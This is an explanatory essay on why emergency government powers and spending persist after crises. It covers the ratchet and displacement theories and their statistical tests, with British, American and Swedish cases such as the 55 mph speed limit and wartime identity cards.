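# Why crisis powers persist and grow: ratchet effects and bureaucratic expansion

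## What it means for a crisis power to persist and grow

Governments take on new powers, taxes and agencies in emergencies such as wars, depressions and epidemics. Some lapse when the danger passes, but others last for decades, and a few come to be used for purposes nobody had in mind at the start. The best-known explanation is the ratchet effect, the claim that government power or spending rises in a crisis and then falls only part of the way back, ending above where it would have been without the crisis. The economist Robert Higgs set out this account at length in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, though it has many critics and there are many competing explanations.

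The national speed limit that the United States adopted after the 1973 oil embargo is a crisis power that outlived its emergency. The U.S. Congress's *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974) pushed the states to adopt a limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. The limit was set to lapse on 30 June 1975, or sooner if the President declared the shortage over. Petrol supplies soon returned to normal, but a year later Congress cancelled the expiry date, as Segal (1987) recounts in *Speed Limits for Motor Vehicles*, and a national limit of some kind lasted until 1995.

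Year-round daylight saving time began on 6 January 1974, also to save energy. According to the House committee report in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 16102* (1974), Congress restored standard time for the coming winter that October because most of the public disliked daylight time in the dark months.

The two laws probably fared so differently because of what people noticed once the measures took effect. The laws came less than three weeks apart and both had expiry dates, so neither the crisis nor the drafting explains the difference. Road deaths fell sharply in 1974, and 73% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured the speed limit. Year-round daylight saving time sent children to school in the dark, and the Department of Transportation could not say with any certainty how much energy it had saved.

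### Persistence, growth and widening

People who say that emergency powers never go away usually mean three things. The first is persistence, meaning that a power stays in force after the danger that justified it has passed. The second is growth, meaning that it comes to take more money, more staff or more people under its rules. The third is widening, meaning that officials use it for purposes other than the original one. Any of these can happen without the others. The national 55 mph speed limit persisted, and its purpose shifted from saving fuel to safety, but it never grew. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Congress let states post 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and returned full control of speed limits to them in 1995.

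Britain's wartime identity card outlasted the war and gained new uses before it was abolished in 1952. Parliament created the register behind it in 1939 for national service, national security and food rationing. Eleven years later, as Agar shows in *Identity cards in Britain*, thirty-nine government agencies were using the records, and people needed the card to collect a parcel or open a Post Office savings account. Police officers routinely asked motorists for it. One motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused in 1950 and took his case to the appeal court. He lost on the law, but the Lord Chief Justice sharply rebuked the police.

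The widening here was partly deliberate. The government had used an earlier register, from 1915, only to tell the Cabinet how many men were still available to fight. Ministers then lost interest and people lost their cards. Sylvanus Vivian, who designed the 1939 system, concluded that a card with no everyday use needed "parasitic vitality", so he tied it to the ration book to make people keep it. Widening can therefore cause a power to persist, as well as happen to one that has already lasted. In data systems, widening is usually called function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines as a change in what a system properly does, so gradual that it transforms the system without anyone noticing.

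Whether a crisis power has ended can also depend on whether one counts declared emergencies or the prohibitions imposed under them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every emergency that American presidents have declared under that 1976 law. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and the President last renewed it in November 2025. A further emergency over Iran, declared in April 1980, remained in effect for a time after an order of January 1981 revoked only its prohibitions.

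Growth can also mean more than one thing. Higgs, in *Government Growth*, distinguishes the size of government (usually its spending as a share of the economy) from its scope, the number of matters it tries to control, and from its power to coerce. These need not grow together. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the American government's scope and power, but the pensions had little effect on federal spending for two decades.

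### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a government spends 12% of national income, and the share has been rising by 0.2 percentage points a year. A war takes it to 50%. Ten years after the war began, spending is back down to 15%. Compared with the last year of peace, the war seems to have left 3 points behind. But ten more years of the old trend would have brought spending to 14% without any war:

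12 + (0.2 × 10) = 14, and 15 − 14 = 1

The war accounts for 1 of the 3 points. The 14% is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the crisis. Every claim about a lasting effect depends on such a figure, even if the person making the claim hasn't worked it out.

The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. At 0.3 points a year, spending would have reached 15% without the war, so there is no ratchet. At 0.1, it would have reached 13%, and the war explains 2 points. The gap also has to last. If spending then rises by only 0.1 points a year while the no-war path keeps rising by 0.2, the two meet after another ten years, and the war merely brought forward some growth that was coming anyway.

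Higgs replies that trends and crises interact. Each crisis changes the economy and politics on which later trends depend, so an analyst who projects the old trend forward may miss part of the crisis's effect. In the example, if growth would have stopped at 12% without the war, the war caused all 3 points. An analyst cannot tell from one country's figures whether it would have stopped, so countries that escaped a crisis are especially useful evidence.

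Statistical work on American federal spending has found fewer ratchets than first appeared, but it has not ruled out the idea. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, found four apparent ratchets in spending since 1800, at the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. After he adjusted for war-related spending and for the dependence of each year's spending on the previous year's, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly. Both fell close to a major change in the underlying growth of spending. The crises may have caused that change, as Higgs would argue, or it may have happened at about that time for other reasons.

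The choice of starting year can mislead as much as the choice of trend. In the figures that Higgs reproduces, the Japanese government spent 8.3% of GDP in 1913, 25.4% in 1937 and 17.5% in 1960. A comparison that starts in 1913 shows a large permanent rise across the Second World War, while one that starts in 1937, when Japan was already fighting in China, shows a fall.

The same problem arises outside budgets. American road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, and Congress made the 55 mph limit permanent because it believed the limit had caused most of the drop. But people had also driven less because petrol was short. Segal notes that a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1984 credited the limit with preventing 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in its first year, which is about a third to a little over half of the drop.

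Higgs has complained that economists look only at spending. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he argues that the more important legacies of an emergency are institutional and ideological. His example is the lawyers and academics who came out of government service in the Second World War with contacts and a taste for power that shaped American foreign policy for decades. He is right that budget data would not show this. But attributing these legacies to the emergency also requires estimating what would have happened without it, which is much harder than extending a trend line for spending.

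### The powers nobody remembers

Most famous examples of crisis powers are famous because they survived. Writers on the subject often cite New York's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, but few cite the wartime rationing of tyres. If a government adopts a hundred emergency measures and ninety lapse, a writer who looks for them in today's statute book will find only the ten that lasted.

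Research on government agencies made the same mistake. In the 1970s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied American agencies that had existed in 1923 or 1973, and found that only 27 of 421 were gone. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method left out every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. Those years include the Depression and the Second World War, so an office that opened for either emergency and closed when it ended could not appear in the sample. Lewis instead counted all the agencies he could find from 1946 to 1997, except advisory commissions and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) were gone by 1997. His article gives the figure as 62%, which does not match its own counts.

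This is good evidence against the idea that agencies are immortal, but weaker evidence against the idea that powers are. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority for it, and that functions usually pass to another agency. In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its work. It also abolished the National Biological Service as an independent agency, which counts as a death too, even though most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey. Most of the 426 agencies also had no obvious connection to an emergency, so the 59% figure doesn't estimate how often crisis powers end.

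Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the old belief that agencies become safer as they age and found that the risk of termination does not simply fall with time. In their model, politicians close an agency only after learning what it is like. Counting the surviving agencies soon after an emergency will therefore overstate how much of the response will last.

A crisis power may also return after it has ended. The federal government used daylight time in both world wars and again in 1974, and in July 2026 the House of Representatives voted to make it permanent, as Hajela (2026) reports in *Congress wants to party like it's 1974*. This time the complaint was about having to change the clocks.

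### When the danger grows too

The ratchet claim is that powers expanded in a crisis stay expanded after the danger declines, so anyone testing it has to track the danger as closely as the powers. If a fire brigade doubles in size because its city has doubled, that growth is not an example of a ratchet, but it may become one if the city later shrinks and the brigade does not.

It is hard to separate a ratchet from a response to new danger, because dangers overlap. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes work on "compounded" crises that uses American nuclear weapons as its case. The government began the programme out of fear of Nazi Germany and expanded it out of fear of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. If the Soviet threat was real, much of that expansion was a response to a new danger, and the ratchet would be only the extra amount that the country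 built because laboratories, factories and habits of secrecy were already in place. In a study of the United States and China from the same symposium, each country's expansion serves as the other's crisis. The growing danger is then partly a product of the growing power, so treating it as an outside cause would understate the ratchet.

Officials often have the best information about a danger and also a stake in how large it looks, which makes their assessments hard to judge. This problem is worst for bodies that governments set up in anticipation of a danger, such as the AI safety institutes founded since 2023, because no one can yet compare the forecasts with what happens.

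A power can also last because the emergency taught people something useful. Before 1973 the states set speed limits, and the crisis had a lasting effect in that, without the embargo, there would very likely have been no national limit to make permanent. But the National Academy panel thought the limit was still saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year in 1983, while adding about a billion hours of travel. Whether the lives saved justified the extra travel time is a separate question from whether there was a ratchet.

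### The competing explanations

The economist Gordon Tullock ended his survey, *Government Spending*, by admitting that governments have grown in recent decades and "economists do not really know why". Hall and Yonk divide most of the theories into those in which citizens demand more government and those in which the state expands for its own reasons. Higgs's account allows for both. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman emphasized what taxpayers will tolerate, and the economist Adolph Wagner emphasized rising national wealth. William Niskanen and Daniel Carpenter focused on the agencies themselves, Niskanen on their budgets and Carpenter on their reputations.

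| Explanation | What keeps the power going | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis ratchet (Higgs) | The emergency leaves behind laws, offices and new beliefs about what government should do. | Power and spending return to the path they would have followed without the crisis. |
| Displacement effect (Peacock and Wiseman) | War accustoms voters to higher taxes, and the tolerance outlasts the war. | Voters in similar countries that stayed at peace accept equally high taxes. |
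| Budget-maximizing (Niskanen) | Heads of agencies seek the largest budget they can obtain. | Agency heads turn down money or duties that they could have had. |
| Bureaucratic reputation (Carpenter) | Legislators, firms and the public believe in the agency's competence, so cutting it is costly. | Well-regarded agencies lose powers as easily as discredited ones. |
| Path dependence and policy feedback | Early choices raise the cost of changing course, and the policy creates groups that defend it. | Legislators abolish a programme although its beneficiaries are many and well organised. |
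| Securitization | Officials present the issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts extraordinary measures. | The measures stay after officials have stopped describing the threat as exceptional. |
| Voter demand, including Wagner's law | Citizens want more from government, especially as they grow richer, and would have got it anyway. | The power survives years of opposition from most voters. |

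Several of these can be true of the same power, and telling them apart requires some detail. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes its survival partly to its lively network of supporters, as policy feedback would predict.

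The speed limit fits that pattern less well, and it hardly fits the picture of an expanding bureaucracy. According to Segal, the Department of Transportation did not move to take highway money from any state for failing to enforce the limit until 1987, when it fined Arizona $510,000, and by then two consumer groups were suing the department for doing too little. Public support seems a likelier explanation for the limit's persistence. In 1986, twelve years after the embargo, 66% of Americans still told Gallup they favoured the limit, though only 17% said they always kept to it.

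## British public spending after two world wars

In 1913 British public authorities spent about 12% of gross national product. In 1923, after the First World War, they spent 24%. The share stayed near a quarter for most of the interwar years, reached almost three-quarters during the Second World War, and then settled at around 40%. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, argued that each war lastingly changed how much tax people would tolerate. They called this the displacement effect. Few economists have tested it directly, and their results disagree.

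| War | Share before | Peak | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 11% (1792) | 29% (1814) | 11% (1841) |
| First World War | 12% (1913) | 52% (1918) | 24–26% (1923–29) |
| Second World War | 26% (1937) | 74% (1943) | 37–42% (1948–55) |

On a chart, the twentieth-century figures form plateaus separated by wartime peaks. Rising prices and population do not account for this pattern. After Peacock and Wiseman adjusted for both, spending per head was still about seven times as high in 1955 as in 1890, and the steps between the plateaus came at the same dates. The size of the second step depends on the starting year, because Britain was already rearming in 1938. The share rose by 11 percentage points from 1937 to 1955, but by only 7 if measured from 1938.

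After the Napoleonic Wars the share returned to its prewar level, though this took about 25 years. Peacock and Wiseman attribute the fall to the politics of the time. In their chapter *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income*, they note that nineteenth-century governments knew a war could raise spending permanently and worked to prevent it. Almost everyone in Parliament agreed that the state should spend as little as possible. Peacock and Wiseman therefore expected wars to leave spending higher only where the state's role was already growing.

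### How a war could raise taxes for good

Their explanation assumes that governments like to spend more, that citizens dislike paying more tax, and that governments have to take some account of what citizens want. The theory chapter, *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, adds that people's views about what the state should provide need not match their views about how much tax is reasonable. Someone may want better schools and still vote against the tax that would pay for them. In quiet times, people's views about tax usually limit spending. Revenue still grows as people get richer, so if they judge taxes by the rate, spending can rise slowly without anyone feeling that the burden has changed.

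A major war breaks this limit. People accept taxes they would have rejected a few years earlier, and the government gets better at collecting them. By the time the war ends, people are used to paying. Peacock and Wiseman compared this to saddling a horse, where the hard part is getting the saddle on. They thought the tax burden in the 1950 budget would have been unthinkable before the war, yet nobody seriously argued for going back. When the Conservatives presented their first postwar budget, Parliament mostly argued about who should gain or lose from the changes, and said little about why taxes were so much higher than in 1937.

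The government can then pay for things it already wanted to do. In Britain, support for social spending had been growing since at least the Liberal government of 1906, and extending the vote had given more power to the people who stood to benefit. War also leaves a government with costs it cannot easily avoid, such as debt interest, pensions for the wounded, and services it has taken over from charities. Much of the new spending goes through central government because central government raised the wartime taxes.

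War also brings problems to light, an effect Peacock and Wiseman called the "inspection process". The Napoleonic Wars exposed how little schooling the poor received, and later wars exposed problems in health and housing. During the Second World War, bombing made it necessary to replace the voluntary hospital services. Peacock and Wiseman saw the National Health Service as partly a result of this and partly a response to people's wish to keep a larger public service in peacetime.

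Inspection and tax tolerance are different reasons for spending to stay high. Through inspection, people learn about an existing problem and may be willing to pay more because they now think the money is needed. Tax tolerance means they have got used to paying. Peacock and Wiseman's evidence does little to separate the two, because their main sign of tolerance was that taxes stayed high without much protest, which is close to the fact they were trying to explain.

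### Debts, defence and the path without war

In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, Peacock and Wiseman found that British civil spending moved to a higher level over each world war, so paying for the last war and preparing for the next do not fully explain why total spending stayed high. Debt interest alone took almost 30% of government spending for a time after the First World War. To isolate civil spending, they subtracted debt interest, then war pensions and compensation for war damage, and finally all defence spending.

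Their own figures support this better for the second war than for the first. Civil spending was about 8% of national product in 1910, 11% in 1920, 13% in 1928 and 16% in 1938, so its share grew more during the interwar peace than across the First World War. It rose to 26% by 1950, then fell to 22% in 1955.

The slow rise between the wars could still be a displacement effect. From 1920 to 1928, defence and the costs left over from the war fell from about 16% of national product to 11%, while civil spending rose by more than half as much as a share of national product. This would fit if the war had raised the amount of tax people would accept and civil programmes had gradually used the revenue. But debt interest could also have kept taxes high for years without changing what people thought reasonable. By the time the debt burden eased, cutting taxes would have meant giving up money that ministers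 had other uses for.

It is also unclear how much Britain would have spent without the wars. Peacock and Wiseman conceded that if spending had kept growing as fast as it did just before 1914, the share would have reached roughly its actual level by 1955. They did not think it useful to speculate about whether that growth would have continued. A straight line through their shares for 1890 and 1913 reaches only about 19% in 1955, around half the real figure. The wars explain either almost none of the increase or most of it, depending on which pre-war years are used for the projection.

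By 1980 there was much less reason than in 1961 to think that British government spending grew mainly during wars. The IEA (2017), a British think tank, published a table that puts spending at 30.0% of GDP in 1937, 32.2% in 1960 and 44.7% in 1980. The share rose by about 2 points between 1937 and 1960, a period that includes the Second World War, and by more than 12 points in the next two decades of peace. The table measures national income differently from Peacock and Wiseman, so its levels are not directly comparable with theirs.

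### Testing for a permanent shift

One way to test the displacement effect is to ask how long any change in spending lasts. The simplest model relates each year's spending to the year before:

gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here gₜ is the government's share of the economy in year t, and a and b are numbers the economist estimates from the data. The shock, eₜ, is whatever else pushed the share up or down that year. Suppose a war adds 10 points to the share. If b is 0.5, 5 points remain after one year and almost nothing after ten. If b is 0.9, about 3.5 points remain after ten years. If b is 1, all 10 points remain permanently.

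In 1998, the economist Brian Goff applied tests of this kind to American data for 1889 to 1995. He found that shocks to spending were long-lasting, particularly after 1930, and took this as support for the displacement effect, according to *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010).

If b is 1, a war has the same permanent effect as a recession or a tax revolt of the same size, so the result doesn't show that war is special. In Britain, the First World War raised the share by about 40 points, and the return to peace lowered it by about 28. With b equal to 1, both changes persist and the share ends about 12 points higher. But the displacement effect is supposed to explain why the cut was smaller than the rise, and the model takes both numbers as given.

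Durevall and Henrekson make a similar criticism of Goff, who tested only whether shocks to spending persisted. Persistent shocks can produce long-run growth only if the upward ones are larger or more common than the downward ones. Goff's main models also included only spending, so the persistence may have come from something he left out. His further tests included GDP but not population growth.

Economists can single out war by adding terms for it:

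gₜ = a + b·gₜ₋₁ + c·Wₜ + d·Pₜ + eₜ

W is 1 during the war and 0 otherwise, while P is 1 in every year after it. The number c measures the extra spending during the war, and d measures any shift that continues afterwards. If b is below 1, the full shift gradually approaches d ÷ (1 − b). For example, if d is 1 point and b is 0.9, the share ends up 10 points higher.

Rasler and Thompson (1985), in *War Making and State Making*, applied a more flexible model of this kind, Box-Tiao intervention analysis, to spending and tax records for Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878. The largest and most intense wars, which they called global wars, tended to produce sudden and permanent increases. Most other wars between states had only temporary effects. The increases appeared in civil as well as military spending, and some came before 1900, although they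 cautioned that the pattern did not hold everywhere.

This is the best statistical support for Peacock and Wiseman, because it compares different kinds of war and covers four countries. The finding that bigger wars produce more lasting changes also fits their idea that only a severe disturbance alters what people will tolerate. But the model also attributes to the war the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 and to nearly all men. If the new voters wanted more social spending, their influence would appear in the model as an effect of the First World War.

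In a structural-break test, the economist looks for dates at which the behaviour of a series changed, without specifying the war dates in advance, and then checks what was happening at the time. *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis* (Henry and Olekalns, 2010) applied this method to British data going back to 1836 and found four breaks in the ratio of spending to GDP, two of which coincided with major social upheavals.

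The result is mixed for the theory, since half of the breaks came without an upheaval to explain them. An earlier version, *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom*, had described all four as possible cases of displacement, but the later wording is more careful. A break shows that spending started to behave differently, which a new tax system or a change of government could cause as well as a war. Holcombe's American study, described earlier, had the same difficulty with the First World War.

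### Booms and slumps

Some economists have extended the ratchet from wars to ordinary recessions. Richard Bird argued in the early 1970s that governments are slow to cut their spending plans when the economy shrinks, so their share of it rises and does not fully fall back. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner blamed politicians, who are happy to run deficits in a slump but reluctant to run surpluses in a boom. Both versions imply that spending responds unequally to good and bad times. In a simplified form:

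change in gₜ = a + p·Uₜ + n·Dₜ + eₜ

U is how far income per head is above its trend in a good year, and D is how far it is below trend in a bad year, written as a negative number. If governments let their share fall in booms and rise in slumps, both p and n are negative. There is a ratchet if the share rises more in a slump than it falls in a boom of the same size. Suppose p is −0.4 and n is −1. When income is 2% above trend, the government's share falls by 0.8%. When income is 2% below trend, the share rises by 2%. After one boom and one equal slump, the share is about 1.2% higher than before.

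Jack Diamond tested for the displacement effect in 1977, using output growth to tell good times from bad, and found no support for it. His model did not allow for delayed effects. Durevall and Henrekson allowed for them in their own test, which compared good and bad times in six overlapping periods each for Britain (1830 to 2006) and Sweden (1800 to 2006).

They found no statistically significant difference for Sweden in any period, but two for Britain. The clearer one, from 1923 to 1936, is based on only fourteen yearly figures, which were used to estimate seven numbers. The other, from 1948 to 2006, was significant only at the lenient 10% level. With twelve comparisons, one result at that level would not be surprising even if there were no real difference.

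The postwar British result also conflicts with the predictions of Bird, Buchanan and Wagner, who all expected spending to jump in bad times, because it grew fastest in good ones. Durevall and Henrekson calculate that this unequal response to good and bad times added close to 10 percentage points to the government's share between 1948 and 1984, about 70% of the total increase. This looks more like a government expanding because it could afford to than one taking advantage of a crisis. Durevall and Henrekson also mention a 2004 study of developed countries by Zvi Hercowitz and Michel Strawczynski, who found that spending rose more in expansions than it fell in contractions, but that the effect on the government's share was temporary.

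Durevall and Henrekson tested the original wartime version more simply, by comparing each year's share with its previous peak. A displacement should appear as a sharp rise without an equally large fall. They saw a clear displacement in Britain after the First World War, but could see one after the Second only by ignoring the existing upward trend. They concluded that ratchets are not a general cause of government growth, and found that Wagner's law also holds only in some periods.

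### Economic crises in other countries

The Depression of the 1930s did not permanently raise British public spending as a share of the economy. The share reached 29% in 1931, when unemployment was high, but was back to 24% by 1935. Peacock and Wiseman thought the experience might still have changed people's attitudes to government in ways the spending figures don't show. In the United States, by contrast, Holcombe identified the Depression as one of two clear ratchets.

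Studies of many countries find a similar mixture. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, using Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's dates for financial crises. They looked at the size and scope of government five and ten years after a crisis, and separately at changes over forty years. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant. Inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over the following decade, which was one of the few fairly reliable results and the opposite of a ratchet effect. Countries that spent more years in crisis also tended to have weaker legal systems and property rights, which is not what people usually mean by a government growing stronger.

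The average effect of crises on policy can be insignificant even when individual effects are large, because they cancel out. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) argued in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* that the response to a crisis depends on who is in power. In 69 countries between 1975 and 2015, they found that sharp slowdowns in growth led to larger increases in spending and regulation under left-wing governments. They also found some evidence that the changes lasted whichever party governed next.

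The strength of that evidence is uncertain. According to its summary, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), an earlier version of the article, found no sign that right-wing governments reversed the increases when they returned to office, and suggested that cuts were possible only during long periods of growth. One proposed reason was that groups which benefit from crisis measures lobby to keep them. The published article says more cautiously that rolling back the state seems possible, but that on average it does not clearly happen as an ideological reaction to crisis policies. If a left-wing government expands the state in a crisis and its opponents later leave the expansion in place, the resulting ratchet depends on an election result as well as on the crisis.

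Neither study covers a crisis on the scale of a world war, and both samples end before the pandemic. They therefore test whether crises in general make governments grow, but are only weak evidence about the extreme cases that Peacock and Wiseman had in mind.

### What the tests support together

A lasting rise in spending is most likely after a very large war. The First World War is the best example. It stands out in Peacock and Wiseman's and Durevall and Henrekson's figures for Britain, and in Holcombe's for the United States. Rasler and Thompson's comparison suggests that smaller wars usually have no such effect. The case for the Second World War is weaker, at least in Britain, because spending was growing before it and grew quickly for decades afterwards. Recessions and financial crises can also raise spending permanently, but they do not usually seem to.

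The evidence for Peacock and Wiseman's explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Spending would have risen in much the same way if voters had got used to higher taxes, if war debts had kept taxes high, or if newly enfranchised people had demanded more from the state. Higgs would add that spending totals miss powers that cost little to use. Testing the displacement effect properly would require knowing what people considered a reasonable tax before and after the war, but there were no opinion polls in Britain in 1913. The nearest substitute is to check whether voters in a country that stayed out of both wars also came to accept similar taxes.

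## Sweden's growth of government without a war

Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, yet its government grew larger than Britain's. Durevall and Henrekson put public spending in 1980 at 60% of GDP in Sweden and 43% in Britain. If wars were the main reason governments grow, Sweden's government should have ended up smaller than Britain's.

| Year | Sweden | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4% | about 12% |
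| 1937 | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| 1960 | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| 1980 | 60.1% | 43% |
| 2006 | 54.3% | 43.5% |

The Swedish figures up to 1980 are from a table that Higgs reproduces, the British figures up to 1960 are from Peacock and Wiseman and the IEA, and the rest are from Durevall and Henrekson. Because the sources differ, gaps of a point or two mean little.

In the table, the British share rose by about 18 percentage points between 1913 and 1937 and the Swedish share by only 6, which fits the crisis account if the First World War had a lasting effect. But Sweden had almost caught up by 1960 without fighting a war, so Britain's war may only have brought forward spending that would have happened anyway. Sweden's share then rose by another 29 points in twenty years of peace, twice as much as between 1937 and 1960.

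Sweden's later crises had the opposite effect to a ratchet. Durevall and Henrekson note that government spending as a share of GDP peaked in 1982 and 1993, both during economic crises, and fell after each. Trading Economics' *Government Spending to GDP* gives the 1993 peak as 70.5%. Some of the fall after a peak is automatic, because GDP recovers and fewer people claim unemployment benefit. But the share kept falling, to well below its 1990 level of 59%, partly because a pension reform capped what the state pays. By 2025 it was 49.9%, close to the EU average of 49.5%, according to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 2.9% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026).

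### Cowen's critique and Caplan's change of mind

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known use of Sweden against the crisis account in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021), an essay he wrote in about 2009. Cowen argued that most of the growth of government would probably have happened without war. Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, but still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. He added that many Western governments were already expanding before 1914, and that they grew a great deal in the 1970s, after a prosperous and relatively calm decade.

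Bryan Caplan, another economist, quoted the essay at length in *Highlights from "Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?"*, on the blog Bet On It. He had believed Higgs's account for more than ten years, but the Swedish example convinced him so completely that at first he didn't check the data. When he did, he changed his mind again, and in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, on the same blog, he called Sweden a red herring. During the Second World War the government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden and 35 in the United States. In Caplan's view, the Swedes had been through the crisis too, because they were frightened and turned to their government for protection even though they did not fight, but he did not think this proved Higgs right.

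Cowen replied in the comments at Econlib (2014) that the war had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan answered that Cowen was changing the argument. He added that, in any case, the trend had steepened in the 1930s and spending had fallen only partway back after 1945. Their chart, from Tullock's Econlib article, covers central government but not local authorities.

For the Second World War, total public spending figures mostly support Cowen. Swedish public spending rose from 10.9% of GDP in 1920 to 16.5% in 1937, about a third of a point a year. At that pace it would have reached about 21% in 1950, but Liberales Institut (2024), a Swiss free-market think tank, puts it below 20%. If that is right, whatever the war added had gone within five years of its end. Caplan could still say that the Depression had already steepened the trend, but emergency relief can account for little of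 this, because spending on benefits and other transfers rose only from 3.1% of GDP in 1930 to 4.3% in 1938.

The effect of the First World War is harder to judge. Durevall and Henrekson think it raised Swedish spending permanently, but in the figures that Higgs reproduces, the spending share was only half a percentage point higher in 1920 than in 1913. The sources may disagree because Durevall and Henrekson had to join two data series, and the earlier one left out transfers.

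### Wagner's law

If war did not make the Swedish government large, perhaps Swedes wanted a large government. The oldest theory of this kind is Wagner's law, the proposition that government's share of the economy rises as a country grows richer. Adolph Wagner, writing in Germany in the late nineteenth century, gave three reasons. A crowded industrial society needs more regulation, policing and enforcement of contracts. People who have met their basic needs want more education, culture and welfare. Some modern undertakings, such as railways, are natural monopolies or need more capital than private companies can raise.

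Durevall and Henrekson tested the law on the same long Swedish and British series as the ratchet, with this equation:

log g = a + β · log y

Here g is the government's share of GDP and y is real income per head. The number β is the percentage by which the share rises when income rises by 1%, so Wagner's law requires it to be above zero. The estimate of β for Sweden from 1920 to 2006 is 0.73. At that value, doubling income would raise a 30% share to about 50%.

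Wagner's law often fails over shorter periods. Before the 1860s β was about −1.2 in Sweden and −1.4 in Britain, meaning that government shrank relative to the economy as people grew richer. From then until 1913 it was positive in both countries, though only weakly in Sweden. The law held again from 1920 until the early 1970s, after which the estimates of β were slightly below zero. A referee of the article objected that nobody should expect the law to hold before a country modernises. This is a fair defence of the law in Sweden's case, but a weaker one in Britain's, because Britain started to modernise several decades earlier.

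Other economists have had similarly mixed results. Durevall and Henrekson found that, of more than forty studies since the early 1990s, about 35% support the law outright, 30% support it with qualifications and 35% do not support it. Wealth alone also cannot explain why Scandinavian governments in the early 2000s spent about 20 percentage points more of GDP than the governments of the United States and Japan, where people were about as rich.

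### Baumol's cost disease

Government can take a growing share of the economy even if voters never ask it to do anything new. The economist William Baumol argued that productivity rises faster in private industry than in public services, because a teacher can't teach many more children without teaching them worse. But schools compete with factories for staff, so teachers' pay rises along with everyone else's. Each lesson therefore costs more relative to a car or a shirt. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

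Suppose that public services make up 20% of all spending, that private productivity grows by 2% a year and that public productivity doesn't grow at all. After 35 years the cost of public services has doubled relative to private goods, since 1.02³⁵ is almost exactly 2. The same mix of output that used to cost 20 + 80 now costs 40 + 80 at the old private prices:

40 ÷ (40 + 80) = 33%

After another 35 years the share would be 50%. The only decision voters have made is to keep the services they had.

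The cost disease is too slow to explain most of the rise in Sweden's public spending share from 31% in 1960 to 60% in 1980. Over those twenty years, the same 2% gap would have raised the share to about 40%, and a 4% gap to about 50%. Even these estimates are too high, because not all public spending goes to services. A pension, for example, is a payment, and the productivity of the official who sends it hardly affects its cost. Durevall and Henrekson think the cost disease matters most in higher education, child care and care of the elderly, but they did not test its effect separately.

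Tullock objected that Baumol's cost disease theory cannot explain why American government spending stayed so low before 1929. One possible answer is that the cost disease has little effect on total spending when public services are small. If they make up 2% of the economy, doubling their relative cost raises their share by less than 2 percentage points.

### Poorer voters and the extension of the vote

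Voters may also want a larger government because others will pay for most of it. In Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's model from the early 1980s, the median voter, the person with the middle income, casts the deciding vote. If five people earn 10, 15, 20, 30 and 75, the average income is 30, but the middle person earns only 20. A 10% tax whose revenue is shared equally costs that person 2 and pays back 3. The middle person will therefore vote for it, and for higher rates too, until taxes discourage so much work that there is less to share.

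The same example shows why extending the vote could make government grow. If only the three richest people can vote, the median voter earns 30, pays 3 in tax and gets 3 back, so he has no reason to want the tax. Once all five can vote, a majority of voters gains from the tax.

Government began to grow in both Sweden and Britain in the late nineteenth century, when more men were gaining the vote, so the timing fits an explanation based on voting rights reasonably well. That explanation fits the twentieth century badly because, as Cowen notes, most Western countries were fully democratic by the 1920s and most of the growth came later. Government also grew in Bismarck's Germany and Franco's Spain, and the groups that had the vote first, such as white male property owners, do not want a tiny government today either.

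Redistribution from rich to poor is also only a small part of the Swedish system. Durevall and Henrekson cite a calculation by the economist Andreas Bergh that 75% of Sweden's redistributive transfers move money between different stages of the same person's life, as when a worker pays taxes at 40 and draws a pension at 70. Many people might prefer to have the state arrange this, but in Meltzer and Richard's model the median voter supports redistribution because richer people pay for it. The economist Peter Lindert found better support for a revised version of the model in data on social spending in developed countries from 1960 to 1981. In his version, middle-income voters favour redistribution when their incomes are close to those of the poor and far below those of the rich.

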